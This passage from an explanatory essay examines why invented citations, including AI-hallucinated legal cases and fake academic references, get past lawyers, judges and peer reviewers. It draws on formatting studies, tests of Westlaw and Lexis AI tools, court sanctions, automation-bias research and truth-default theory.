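Even this small effect is uncertain. Any of the six typefaces could have come out ahead, and the usual correction for six comparisons raises the p-value to about 0.04, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Morris also used only one passage. Kent Anderson, a publisher who wrote the Scholarly Kitchen post, points out that changing the typeface also changes the spacing and other features of the text, so the effect may not come from the letter shapes.

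Anderson thinks Baskerville helps because readers hardly notice it, which is a version of the processing-fluency theory. One of his readers suggested instead that people trust it because they have mostly seen it in serious publications. The runner-up, Computer Modern, fits the second idea slightly better, because scholars know it from papers typeset with TeX, a program common in mathematics and physics. Neither idea gives an invented reference much of an advantage, since it appears in the same typeface as the genuine ones around it. (Type that is deliberately hard to read, which some researchers have used to slow readers down, is a separate matter.)

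### Brain images, equations and charts

Other researchers have tested the effect of adding material that looks scientific but tells the reader nothing new. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that students rated the reasoning in short neuroscience articles more highly when the text came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. Some of the reasoning was poor, such as the claim that watching television improves mathematical ability because both use the same part of the brain.

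Robert Michael, Eryn Newman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2013 with nearly 2,000 people in ten experiments. They combined their data with the original results and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people accept an article's conclusions. In Newman's work on trivia claims, uninformative photographs did make the claims seem truer, which suggests that pictures can still matter in other settings.

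Charts have a similar record. In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported a study of only about 60 people, in which 97% believed a drug worked when its description included a chart, compared with 68% when they read the same information as text alone. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen tried to replicate the result in four experiments with 623 people and found that the chart made the text no more persuasive, and sometimes less. In 2018 Cornell University found that Wansink had misreported research data, which is another reason to give the original result little weight.

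Kimmo Eriksson's "nonsense maths" experiment of 2012 has held up better, but it has been tested less. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts, and he added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper to one of them, chosen at random. On average, people rated the abstract with the equation more highly unless their degrees were in mathematics, science or technology. The experiment used only two abstracts and one added sentence, so it needs the kind of repeat testing that the brain-image findings have had.

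If Eriksson's result is sound, it is the most relevant of the three to invented references, because the equation impressed the people least able to judge it. Peer reviewers are in a similar position when a paper cites work from another field, as the machine-learning reviewers were when they saw a false reference to nine power engineers.

### Bold text, lists and votes

The best recent evidence on formatting comes from voting websites like *Search Arena* and the French government's Compar:IA. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used the same Bradley-Terry method to analyse about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models.

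The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose when each feature increased by one standard deviation. The last column converts the fuller estimate into the chance of beating an otherwise equal answer, using the formula odds / (1 + odds).

| Feature | Odds, counting formatting only | Odds, counting length and language too | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
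| Headings | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Length | not included | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Variety of vocabulary | not included | +16.8% | 53.9% |

Voters modestly preferred answers with more bold text. This preference shrank once the analysis included other features, because long answers tend to have more of every kind of formatting. Varied vocabulary, which a voter can notice only by reading, was more closely associated with winning than any kind of formatting.

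The link between bold text and votes was much weaker in conversations of more than one turn, while the link between vocabulary and votes hardly changed. Perhaps people who spend longer with an answer depend less on its appearance. But users chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may differ in other ways.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that ten AI systems had each trained from the same starting model. Visitors to a research conference and a website judged the results without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round. The estimates for particular kinds of formatting were unstable. Bold text helped in the first round, but its estimated effect was almost zero in the second, about two weeks later. Each round had only about 800 to 1,100 votes for this analysis, so the French estimates are more reliable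 than these.

### How leaderboards correct for style

Leaderboards that rank models by votes can adjust for these preferences. Arena.ai, a leading public leaderboard, has shown adjusted rankings by default since May 2025. Its method, which Huang and colleagues copied, compares the two answers on length and on the number of headings, list items and bold passages. For each feature it calculates

*x* = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B).

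If answer A has 12 bold passages and answer B has 4, *x* is the difference divided by the total, or 0.5. The method rescales these values and gives each feature its own term in the Bradley-Terry formula. It uses the votes to estimate the features' weights and the models' ratings together. The adjusted ranking uses only the ratings, as though every answer had the same length and formatting.

Such adjustments can change model rankings considerably. In the French data, Mistral's mistral-large-2512 fell from third to 24th after adjusting for formatting alone. When Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, one of NVIDIA's own models led its closest rival by 21 points before the adjustment and by one point after.

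Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and style-adjusted rankings with external tests of ability and found no evidence that the adjustment brought the rankings closer to the test results. A longer, better organised answer may be more complete, so correcting for style can also discount part of what makes an answer good. They recommend publishing both rankings.

Training on these preferences affects both the length and the formatting of a model's answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a model trained with an automated judge of English-language preferences wrote much longer answers with more headings, bold text and lists. In the second round of the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the AI systems received people's votes and continued training. One chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the chatbot's rating rose sharply even after the adjustment for style.

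As in the citation studies, none of these voters had to decide whether a source was real. Lawyers also expect different formatting in a brief than website visitors expect in a chat window.

### What a template supplies

Much of a professional document's appearance comes from software, and did so long before chatbots.

| Feature | What produces it | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Court caption | a form in a word processor | the writer had the form and the case details |
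| Numbered headings | the word processor's outline tool | the document has sections |
| Two-column page | a style file from the conference or publisher | the writer used the right file |
| Consistent references | reference software such as BibTeX | every entry went through the same program |

BibTeX stores each reference as a set of fields, such as author, title and year, and prints them in the chosen style. It doesn't check whether the work exists, so it formats a reference to an invented paper as neatly as one to a real paper. Consistent punctuation and italics are therefore evidence that the writer used the software, but they don't show whether the writer has read the sources.

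A legal document's form used to be some evidence of its writer's training, because someone had to choose the right motion, arrange the arguments in the order a judge expects and fill in the template with suitable authority. For a brief, that was usually a lawyer or someone who had worked for one. A language model can now fill in the template too, so good organisation, like polished prose, is weaker evidence than it was.

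Some judges still treat polished formatting as evidence of who prepared a document. In *Andre v. Warden*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut found a self-represented man's filings "unusually well-written and formatted" for someone without a lawyer and took this as a sign that a lawyer had drafted them. It ordered him to say under penalty of perjury who had. In August 2025 he replied that a typing service had helped him prepare and format the papers. The court also had his handwritten filings from other courts, which did not match these. A reader with a single document can't make that comparison.

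Conventional formatting probably works mostly by giving readers no reason to doubt a document. Anderson recalls that every journal redesign he worked on included a wish to change the type, but everyone felt something was "wrong" if the new type strayed too far from traditional letterforms. On this view, a brief's caption affects belief mainly when it is incorrect, because the error can make readers suspicious.

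### When formatting gave the drafting away

In January 2025, LiveVideo.AI filed a motion in its New York lawsuit against Shari Redstone and others, with the typed signature of its lawyer, Alfred Constants. In *Livevideo.AI Corp v. Redstone* (2025), Magistrate Judge Barbara Moses noted the filing's odd formatting, poor legal citations, incomplete sentences and quotations from irrelevant cases. The tenth page of the brief also contained the words "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text", followed by a note about removing duplicate ideas. She called this a telltale sign of ChatGPT or a similar tool.

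The leftover sentence is much stronger evidence of AI than the other faults. Chatbots rarely write broken sentences, so a person probably wrote the jumbled passages or pasted them together from pieces. When Moses questioned him about a similar brief filed the next month, Constants admitted that he had not written, reviewed or filed it and did not know its purpose. She found substantial evidence that the company's founder, Brad Greenspan, had written it and filed it through the lawyer's account.

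Moses recommended dismissing the case, a $10,000 penalty and limits on further motions. Judge Dale Ho adopted her report in September 2025, but the company kept filing. In June 2026 he ordered payment of $85,056 in fees and costs, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026). Ho wrote that nearly all the new motions contained signs of AI fabrication: nonexistent cases, remnants of prompts and "formatting unchanged from that produced by AI platforms".

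The article doesn't describe that formatting. If it was the bold text and lists common in chatbot answers, then the same features that win votes on a comparison website made a court filing look machine-written. Lawyers and judges know what a brief should look like, so they can spot unusual formatting without opening any sources. But this works only if the drafter leaves the chatbot's formatting in place.

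## Does a trusted research platform make its AI tool's errors harder to doubt?

A reviewer who finds nothing odd in a brief's layout may still want to know where its cases came from. American lawyers find Westlaw and Lexis the most reassuring sources. Their owners, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, have dominated legal research for decades. Both companies now offer AI tools that answer questions in full sentences with links to cases. Lawyers may trust those answers because the databases earned their trust long before the tools existed.

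### What the databases vouch for

Westlaw's publisher also prints the Federal Reporter, so a citation such as 276 F.3d 659 refers to a volume and page in its own books. Its editors collect court opinions, summarize them and put a red flag on rulings that later courts have overturned. Lexis has a similar service called Shepard's. A lawyer who found a case in either database could be sure that a court had decided it, but still had to check whether it supported the point it was cited for.

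In an AI answer, a language model writes the sentence about the case. The link still shows that the case exists, but no editor has compared the sentence with the opinion. Thomson Reuters' marketing relies on existing trust in Westlaw, describing its assistant, CoCounsel Legal, as grounded in Westlaw content that "your small firm already trusts".

Experience can add to the confusion. Suppose a lawyer has opened 100 links in such answers and every one led to a real case. If the links are independent of one another, the lawyer can be 95% confident that the share of fake ones is below

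1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

This is good evidence that the next link will work, but unless the lawyer also read the 100 opinions, it is not evidence that the next case supports the sentence beside it.

### How a good record discourages checking

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students monitored a simulated flight using gauges they knew were always right. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, about 59% of the students who had it responded correctly, compared with 97% of those who worked without it. The researchers called the misses errors of omission. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time although the gauges contradicted it, which the researchers called errors of commission.

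Both kinds of error have equivalents in legal research. A lawyer makes an error of omission when no red flag appears and they miss that a ruling is no longer good law. Repeating a false summary without clicking through to the opinion is an error of commission.

Professional pilots made the same mistakes in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. When an automated message falsely reported an engine fire, almost all of them shut the engine down, and many later remembered warning signs that had not been there. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference, but those who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments.

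A steady record seems to make people less watchful. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people did several flight tasks at once while a computer watched the engines. They caught about a third of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between good and bad periods. When watching the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all of the failures. Competing demands on attention therefore matter as much as trust, which suggests that a lawyer facing a deadline is at more risk than one with more time.

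In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found something similar with a language model. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. One group received correct advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. The gap overstates the bias, because the first group also benefited from correct advice, but it shows that the training was not enough to protect the doctors from the errors. The professionals whom Friedman and colleagues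 tested in 2026 also accepted many wrong answers from GPT-5.

None of these experiments involved lawyers, and none showed people the same answer under both a trusted name and an unfamiliar one, so the claim that Westlaw's name makes its AI's errors harder to doubt is an inference from them. The inference is more plausible because checking takes more work for a lawyer, who has to read an opinion, than for the pilots and students, who could glance at another instrument.

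### How a tool with real sources still goes wrong

Legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds documents before the model writes:

1. Software converts the question into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It compares this list with those of stored passages and picks the closest. A common measure is the cosine, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), where *q* is the question's list and *d* the passage's. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
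3. The model receives the question and the chosen passages, and writes an answer with links.

A legal AI tool can fail at any step of answering a question. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool cited Luther v. Locke, a real case decided by a different judge. The researchers suspect that the software matched the word "judge" and the name Luther. In another test, the tool confused the "moral wrong" doctrine, which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, with "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

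The model can also misread a passage after retrieving it successfully. In one answer, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' ownership of what they made in the online game Second Life, but the opinion was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.

The platforms' own warning systems do not solve this. Lexis+ AI gave an outdated abortion standard and cited Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds, a real case that no court had overturned. Reynolds discussed Casey, an earlier ruling that the Supreme Court had since overruled. The positive Shepard's symbol next to Reynolds was correct for that case but did not apply to the sentence the model had written. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated rules from overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues think the software may add citations after writing the text and leave out any case with a red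 flag. If so, the lawyer sees neither the flag nor the case, which makes an error of omission more likely.

Sometimes no stored document answers the question. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested how models behave when this happens. Each of 5,314 items contained a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and the model had to pick the right description from a list. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case and added the option "none". Six general models still picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those items. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna did so in 60% of them and gave its wrong choices an average confidence of 91%.

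More cautious models sometimes reject the right answer. Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, wrongly chose an option in only 30% of the items with no right answer, but it rejected the right answer in 26% of the others. These models had no search tool and ran at low reasoning settings, so the figures are not error rates for Westlaw or Lexis. But they show why a tool may cite the nearest case when it should report that it found nothing.

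### The Stanford test of 2024

The main independent test of the big platforms' tools is now more than two years old. Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions on which the tools failed. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 were about simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to three legal tools in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

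They graded each answer on whether it was correct and whether its sources supported it. An answer was "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support its main claims. For example, an answer that cited Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage would be misgrounded. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but cited no sources. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

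| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 17% | 62% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database. Ask Practical Law AI did so mostly by not answering.

Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's tool made more errors partly because its answers were longer, with an average of 350 words to Lexis's 219. Length explains only part of the gap. If errors occurred at the same rate per word in both, a 21% chance of error in 219 words would become

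1 − 0.79^(350/219) ≈ 31%

in 350 words, well short of 44%. The causes also differed. The researchers attributed 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations at least partly to faulty reasoning about the documents, and 47% of Lexis's at least partly to poor retrieval.

The grades are somewhat uncertain. A fourth reader regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates may not apply to everyday use.

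Both companies objected. The first version of the study had tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, a tool for how-to guides, but not its Westlaw research tool. Thomson Reuters complained that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for this use, according to LawSites (2024), a blog on legal technology. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool answered accurately more often than Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

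LexisNexis argued that the definition of hallucination was too broad. Jeffrey Pfeifer, an executive there, told LawSites that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate and that a version released in late April had fixed many of the problems. He defended the claim of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" by saying that users can open every linked reference. That claim is about whether the cited source exists, but in most of the researchers' examples the source doesn't support the statement it is cited for. The wording makes it easy for customers to assume, wrongly, that "hallucination-free" covers both.

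### Later tests

The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the Stanford study in 2025, but newer tools have succeeded the ones it covers. LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August.

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a newer comparison of three smaller legal tools, ChatGPT and lawyers on 210 research questions. LawSites (2025) reports that the legal tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, while the lawyers averaged 71%. The legal tools scored 76% for the quality of their sources and ChatGPT scored 70%. vLex withdrew its tool before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and there still seem to be no independent error rates for their tools, CoCounsel Legal and Protégé.

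The lawyers' score shows that research without AI also produces errors. But 80% leaves one answer in five wrong in some way, and the test did not measure whether readers notice the errors.

### Court filings drafted with specialist tools

Sanctions orders give some idea of what these tools produce. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the judges first suspected AI because the appeal brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Its metadata also listed CoCounsel as the author, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*.

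Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years' experience, was challenging an increase in a client's sentence for leading a drug operation. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours. The brief cited real authorities but contained three invented quotations, one of them from the federal sentencing guidelines' commentary. It also misstated two rulings. It said the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in United States v. Washington, when the court had upheld it. The court searched other authorities and found no similar wording, so Howe had not just mixed up his sources.

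The judges refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and passed the matter on for possible discipline. They wrote that lawyers must understand a tool's risks "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited the Stanford study. Howe had told them he was not familiar with the program. He spent six hours improving the draft without checking its quotations, much as LoDuca had read for flow.

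In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.com Inc*, a Pennsylvania trademark case, Kearney (2026) found eight places where a motion relied on authorities that did not support its claims, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were misquoted. The opposing lawyers had noticed one. Yen-Yi Anderson, the New York lawyer responsible, swore that a new law clerk had researched mainly with LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Protégé and had assured her that the citations were right. Anderson had fired the clerk, so she was not a neutral witness, and her statement doesn't establish which tool produced which error. Her co-counsel signed the motion without reading the cases.

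In these errors, as in the Stanford test, the cases were real but the quotations or descriptions were false. Other accounts describe the same pattern. According to Demir, a federal court in New York reviewed filings in October 2026 whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. One lawyer interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer might describe a split among the state's courts and cite a case that did not contain what the answer attributed to it.

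An AI tool labeled as professional may not draw on a case database. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes a 2025 Wyoming case in which lawyers at Morgan & Morgan, a large injury firm, cited eight cases that the firm's own AI platform had invented. Lawyers in Lacey v. State Farm, a California insurance dispute, used both specialist tools and a general chatbot, which makes it harder to tell where their errors came from.

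### Do specialist tools fail less often?

The vendors argue that their tools are much safer than general chatbots. An article in Fortune (2026) makes this argument on the grounds that a general model produces text that looks right but cannot verify that a case exists, so better training will not fix the problem. This is a fair criticism of a chatbot without search, but a weaker one of a chatbot that can look cases up, and a model with a database may still describe its cases incorrectly. Thomson Reuters claims accuracy of at least 95% for tools built on curated legal databases and 60–70% for public AI. The Vals test found no such gap, although it did not include Thomson Reuters' products.

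There is better evidence for a smaller advantage. Some comes from the Stanford comparison with GPT-4, and some from a 2025 trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, in which 127 law students did legal tasks with vLex's Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or without AI. Work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more. According to The Straits Times, Charlotin's database also suggests that specialist tools are more reliable, because most of its cases involve ordinary chatbots, particularly ChatGPT.

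The database is weak evidence for this. About 60% of its American cases involve people without lawyers, who are unlikely to subscribe to Westlaw or Lexis, so chatbots would dominate the list even if every tool failed equally often. It also contains only the errors that somebody noticed, and errors from specialist tools are probably harder to notice, because finding a false description requires checking whether the source supports it.

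A tool with fewer errors may therefore let more of them reach a court. Roughly,

errors that get through = errors produced × share that the reviewer misses.

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 citations in 100 wrong, mostly by inventing cases, and a reviewer misses 20% of the errors, so two get through. If a specialist tool gets only 5 in 100 wrong, but the errors are misattributions and the reviewer misses 60% of them, three get through. These numbers are invented. The vendors' and researchers' figures cover only how often the tools make errors, and nobody seems to have measured what share of those errors reviewers miss for either kind of tool.

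### Invented cases inside the databases

For a few days in June 2023, even checking whether a case existed in Westlaw or Lexis could mislead. Castel had attached the text of the invented Varghese decision to his sanctions opinion in *Mata*, with a watermark forbidding anyone to cite it. Both databases loaded the opinion with the full text of Varghese and turned the citations inside it into links. According to UNC Law Library, one of its librarians noticed and wrote to contacts at the databases. Within days both companies had added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image, so that users could see the fake decision but not follow its citations.

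When a ruling discusses unverified citations that were probably generated by AI, Westlaw adds a notice saying so at the top, usually within a day or two. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a new notice with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark, and planned to let users jump to the first suspected hallucination in a ruling and see what kind it is. By 5 June, 889 rulings on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw had a notice about such citations.

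Both databases have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real one at the same address. An automatic link from the invented Holliday case in *Mata*, for example, would open Gibbs v. Maxwell House. A reader who takes a working link as proof that a case exists would be wrongly reassured. Lexis's new system should prevent such links.

The notices may protect human readers better than AI tools. A sanctions order often quotes the invented holding in the words a lawyer would search for, and retrieval software looks for similar wording. If the software passes only that excerpt to the model, it may leave out the warning at the top of the ruling. It is unclear whether the companies already guard against this. A judge might also cite an invented case in good faith, and the citation would carry no warning until someone caught it. Charlotin's database includes some judges' own orders.

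So far Varghese has not spread. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only the Fifth Circuit had cited Varghese, using it as an example of the danger when it disciplined a lawyer.

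## Are reviewers deceived by invented references, or do they not look at them?

Smooth prose, exact page numbers and a trusted platform's name can influence only readers who look at a citation. In most experiments on these features, researchers showed people a statement or an answer and asked them to judge it. Lawyers, judges and peer reviewers choose what to read, and some of them skip the references.

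Fakes could therefore get through for two different reasons. Reviewers may read an invented reference, find it convincing and see no need to check it. Or they may never inspect it, so it would have got through whatever it looked like. A simple formula combines the two:

chance that a fake gets past one reviewer = (1 − *q*) + *q* × *d*,

where *q* is the chance that the reviewer inspects the reference and *d* is the chance that a reviewer who inspects it accepts it. Suppose reviewers inspect one reference in ten. An absurd fake that nobody would accept on inspection (*d* = 0) still gets past 90% of them. A flawless one gets past them all, so looking genuine adds only ten percentage points. If reviewers inspect eight references in ten, the absurd fake gets past only 20% of them, and appearance makes most of the difference.

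There is also a middle case, in which a reader takes in the names and dates in a reference without asking whether the source exists. Truth-default theory is an attempt to explain why readers so rarely ask.

### Belief as the starting point

Timothy Levine, who studies communication at the University of Oklahoma, developed the theory from experiments on lying. Its central idea is that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and that the possibility of a lie usually doesn't occur to them. In *When to believe lies*, Levine gives an example that happens to involve a reference. He mentions his own book, *Duped*, and then remarks that most readers will not have wondered whether he really wrote it.

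Levine published the full theory in a 2014 journal article. Targow (2020) attached the article to a California murder appeal in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, arguing that jurors had heard nothing early in the trial that would help them doubt a key witness.

Levine distinguishes the truth-default from truth-bias. Truth-bias is the tendency to believe messages whether or not they are honest, and researchers measure it as the share of messages that people judge honest. The truth-default, which may explain this bias, is a state of mind in which people passively presume honesty, either because they never consider deceit or because they consider it but find too little evidence.

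There is strong evidence for truth-bias, the tendency to believe messages more often than doubt them. Across hundreds of experiments, people sorting truths from lies were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They showed this bias even though they knew that some of the messages were lies. Levine writes in *Truth Default Theory* that even the participants he made highly suspicious in his first experiment remained truth-biased. These experiments tested statements by people, so the 54% figure does not estimate how well people judge references.

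The evidence for the default itself is weaker. David Clare and Levine exposed people to true and false messages and asked some of them to list their thoughts. Fewer than 5% mentioned honesty or deception when the researchers had not raised the subject. This supports the theory, but people may consider a possibility without writing it down, and the study was still unpublished when Levine cited it in 2014.

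### Why rare fakes are hard to catch

Levine argues that believing by default is sensible because most people are honest most of the time. He and Hee Sun Park expressed this as a formula in 2001:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies).

The same formula applies to references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that models had fabricated about 0.39% of the references in arXiv papers by August 2025. A reader who accepted them all would be right about 99.6% of the time. A more sceptical reader who correctly identified 90% of the genuine references and 90% of the fakes would be right only 90% of the time, because they would reject far more genuine references than there were fakes.

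Readers who care only about their overall accuracy should therefore never doubt a reference. But the formula counts every mistake equally, even though relying on an invented case harms a lawyer far more than a needless look-up. Readers can also be slow to notice that the share of fakes has changed. A journal editor who did well to trust references in 2019 may miss fakes by doing the same now.

### What makes people suspicious

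Levine lists five kinds of event that can end the truth-default. The table gives an equivalent of each for an invented reference.

| Trigger | Equivalent for an invented reference |
|---|---|
| An apparent motive to deceive | weak, because the writer usually believes the source is real |
| A suspicious manner | placeholder names, or a chatbot's remarks left in the text |
| A message that contradicts itself | Mack v. Anderson, which the brief credited to the Illinois Supreme Court but cited to a lower court's reports |
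| A conflict with what the reader knows | a specialist sees an unfamiliar book by a colleague |
| A warning from someone else | an opponent's letter or a software alert |

The theory has two thresholds. A strong enough trigger makes people suspicious, and they start looking for evidence. If they find enough, they decide the message is a lie. If they don't, they may stay suspicious for a while, but in time they go back to believing.

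Schwartz's account of *Mata* follows this pattern, though Judge Castel doubted much of it. Schwartz said he searched for Varghese, couldn't find it, asked ChatGPT whether it was real and accepted the answer. Some people never reach the first threshold even when a search fails. A reader of a statistics blog recalled making up a reference as a joke, roughly "Smith, J. & Wesson, P. (1999)" in the *Journal of Applied Proctology*. Several people complained that they couldn't find the article, apparently thinking the search had gone wrong.

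The theory is about deliberate deception, so it needs some adjustment to fit invented references. Levine counts a false message as honest if the sender neither intends to mislead anyone nor knows they are doing so. By that definition, a lawyer who files an invented case believing it is real is being honest. The lawyer has no motive to hide anything and no reason to seem nervous, so two of the five triggers are usually missing.

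The theory fits well in other respects. Levine argues that manner is a poor guide to honesty, because some people seem honest and others don't, whether or not they are telling the truth. Outside the laboratory, people mostly discover lies later, through a confession or by comparing what someone said with other evidence. Levine also found that experts who could question suspected cheaters freely were right more than 90% of the time. Castel's order that LoDuca produce copies of the cases worked similarly, by bringing out text that contradicted itself.

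### Objections to the theory

Chris Street's rival theory, set out in *ALIED* (2015), describes people as "adaptive lie detectors" with no default towards belief. They weigh the information they have by how useful they think it is, and they reach a judgement of "true" in the same way as a judgement of "false". On this account, readers who know that nearly all references are genuine, and who see nothing odd in the one before them, will accept it because it is most likely genuine.

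In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street (2024) compare their two theories and agree that they often predict the same behaviour. Both theories predict that a reader will accept a well-formed fake, but they seem to differ on what happens when readers learn that fakes have become common. Street's theory implies that readers should become slightly more doubtful of every reference, while Levine's implies that little should change unless the news is strong enough to act as a trigger, after which readers would begin to check.

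ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) raise a different objection. They suggest that people may detect more lies than they report. Someone who accuses another person of lying risks their own reputation if they are wrong, and proof often takes time to find. Indirect tests also suggest that people may sense lies without being aware of it. That part of the argument has little bearing on a printed reference, which has no facial expression or tone of voice to react to.

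The consequences of a false accusation matter more. A peer reviewer who can't find a cited paper may suspect that the authors invented it, but may also know that databases have gaps. Asking the authors to check the reference is safer than alleging fabrication, and saying nothing is easier than either. Reviewers at the large AI conferences are anonymous to the authors, which should make them less reluctant to speak up.

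### Good faith in review and candour in court

Peer review depends on a similar presumption of honesty. Reviewers ask whether the method is sound and the conclusions follow, and they generally assume that the authors ran the experiments they describe and read the papers they cite. In the comments on a January 2026 statistics blog post about what conferences should do about papers with invented references (Jessica, in *Machine learning research is not serious research and therefore hallucinated references are*), one person seemed to suggest that readers should screen papers for fakes. Another replied that this was like having to check every $10 bill for forgery. Levine similarly argues that conversation would hardly work if people had to verify everything they heard.

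American lawyers' duty of candour forbids them to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court, and requires them to disclose binding rulings against them that the other side has missed. In federal court, signing a filing also certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A judge therefore has good reason to assume that the cases in a brief exist. But a lawyer who cites an invented case because they trusted a chatbot hasn't knowingly made a false statement. Only the duty to inquire guards against that mistake, and the judge can't tell from the brief whether the lawyer fulfilled it.

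Courts have an advantage over journals in catching invented references, because the opposing side gains by finding mistakes. Peer reviewers are usually volunteers, and they get no credit for checking a reference list.

Researchers also disagree about how much references matter. The blog's author argues that conferences should treat an invented reference as seriously as an invented experimental result, because both serve as evidence. The NeurIPS board was more lenient about the 53 accepted papers that GPTZero had identified, saying that incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. One commenter called many citations a formality, such as the study that health researchers cite to show that a disease is bad. Reviewers who think this way have little reason to check the references, however convincing or odd they look.

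### Evidence that reviewers don't look

One of the 53 papers cites a 2023 driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a note that the web address or arXiv number is "to be updated". Three to five experts reviewed each of the few papers with leftover template text, including this one. Ansari concludes that checking citations is not part of reviewers' normal work at leading AI conferences.

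A reader can see that "Firstname Lastname" is not a person without opening the source, so the reference can't have fooled anyone who read it carefully. This means *d* in the earlier formula is close to zero. If four reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss such a reference is (1 − *q*)⁴, which is 66% if each inspects one reference in ten and 6% if each inspects half.

We can't infer *q* from a few surviving placeholders, because reviewers may have caught many others. A fairer test would compare the share of fakes that contain placeholder text in submissions and in accepted papers. If that share fell from, say, 12% in submissions to 6% in accepted papers, it would suggest that appearance mattered. If it stayed the same, reviewers were probably not looking. GPTZero has screened both submissions and accepted papers, but for different conferences. The share could also fall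 because careless authors may write weaker papers, which reviewers reject for other reasons.

Some of these references may also have entered the papers after review, since authors revise accepted papers before publication. A friend of the blog's author gave a language model a list of correct references shortly before a deadline and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper and credited it to the friend and several famous researchers. The same could happen when authors prepare a final version that no reviewer will see. Changes made after review can't explain all the fakes, however, because GPTZero also found them in ICLR submissions that were still under review.

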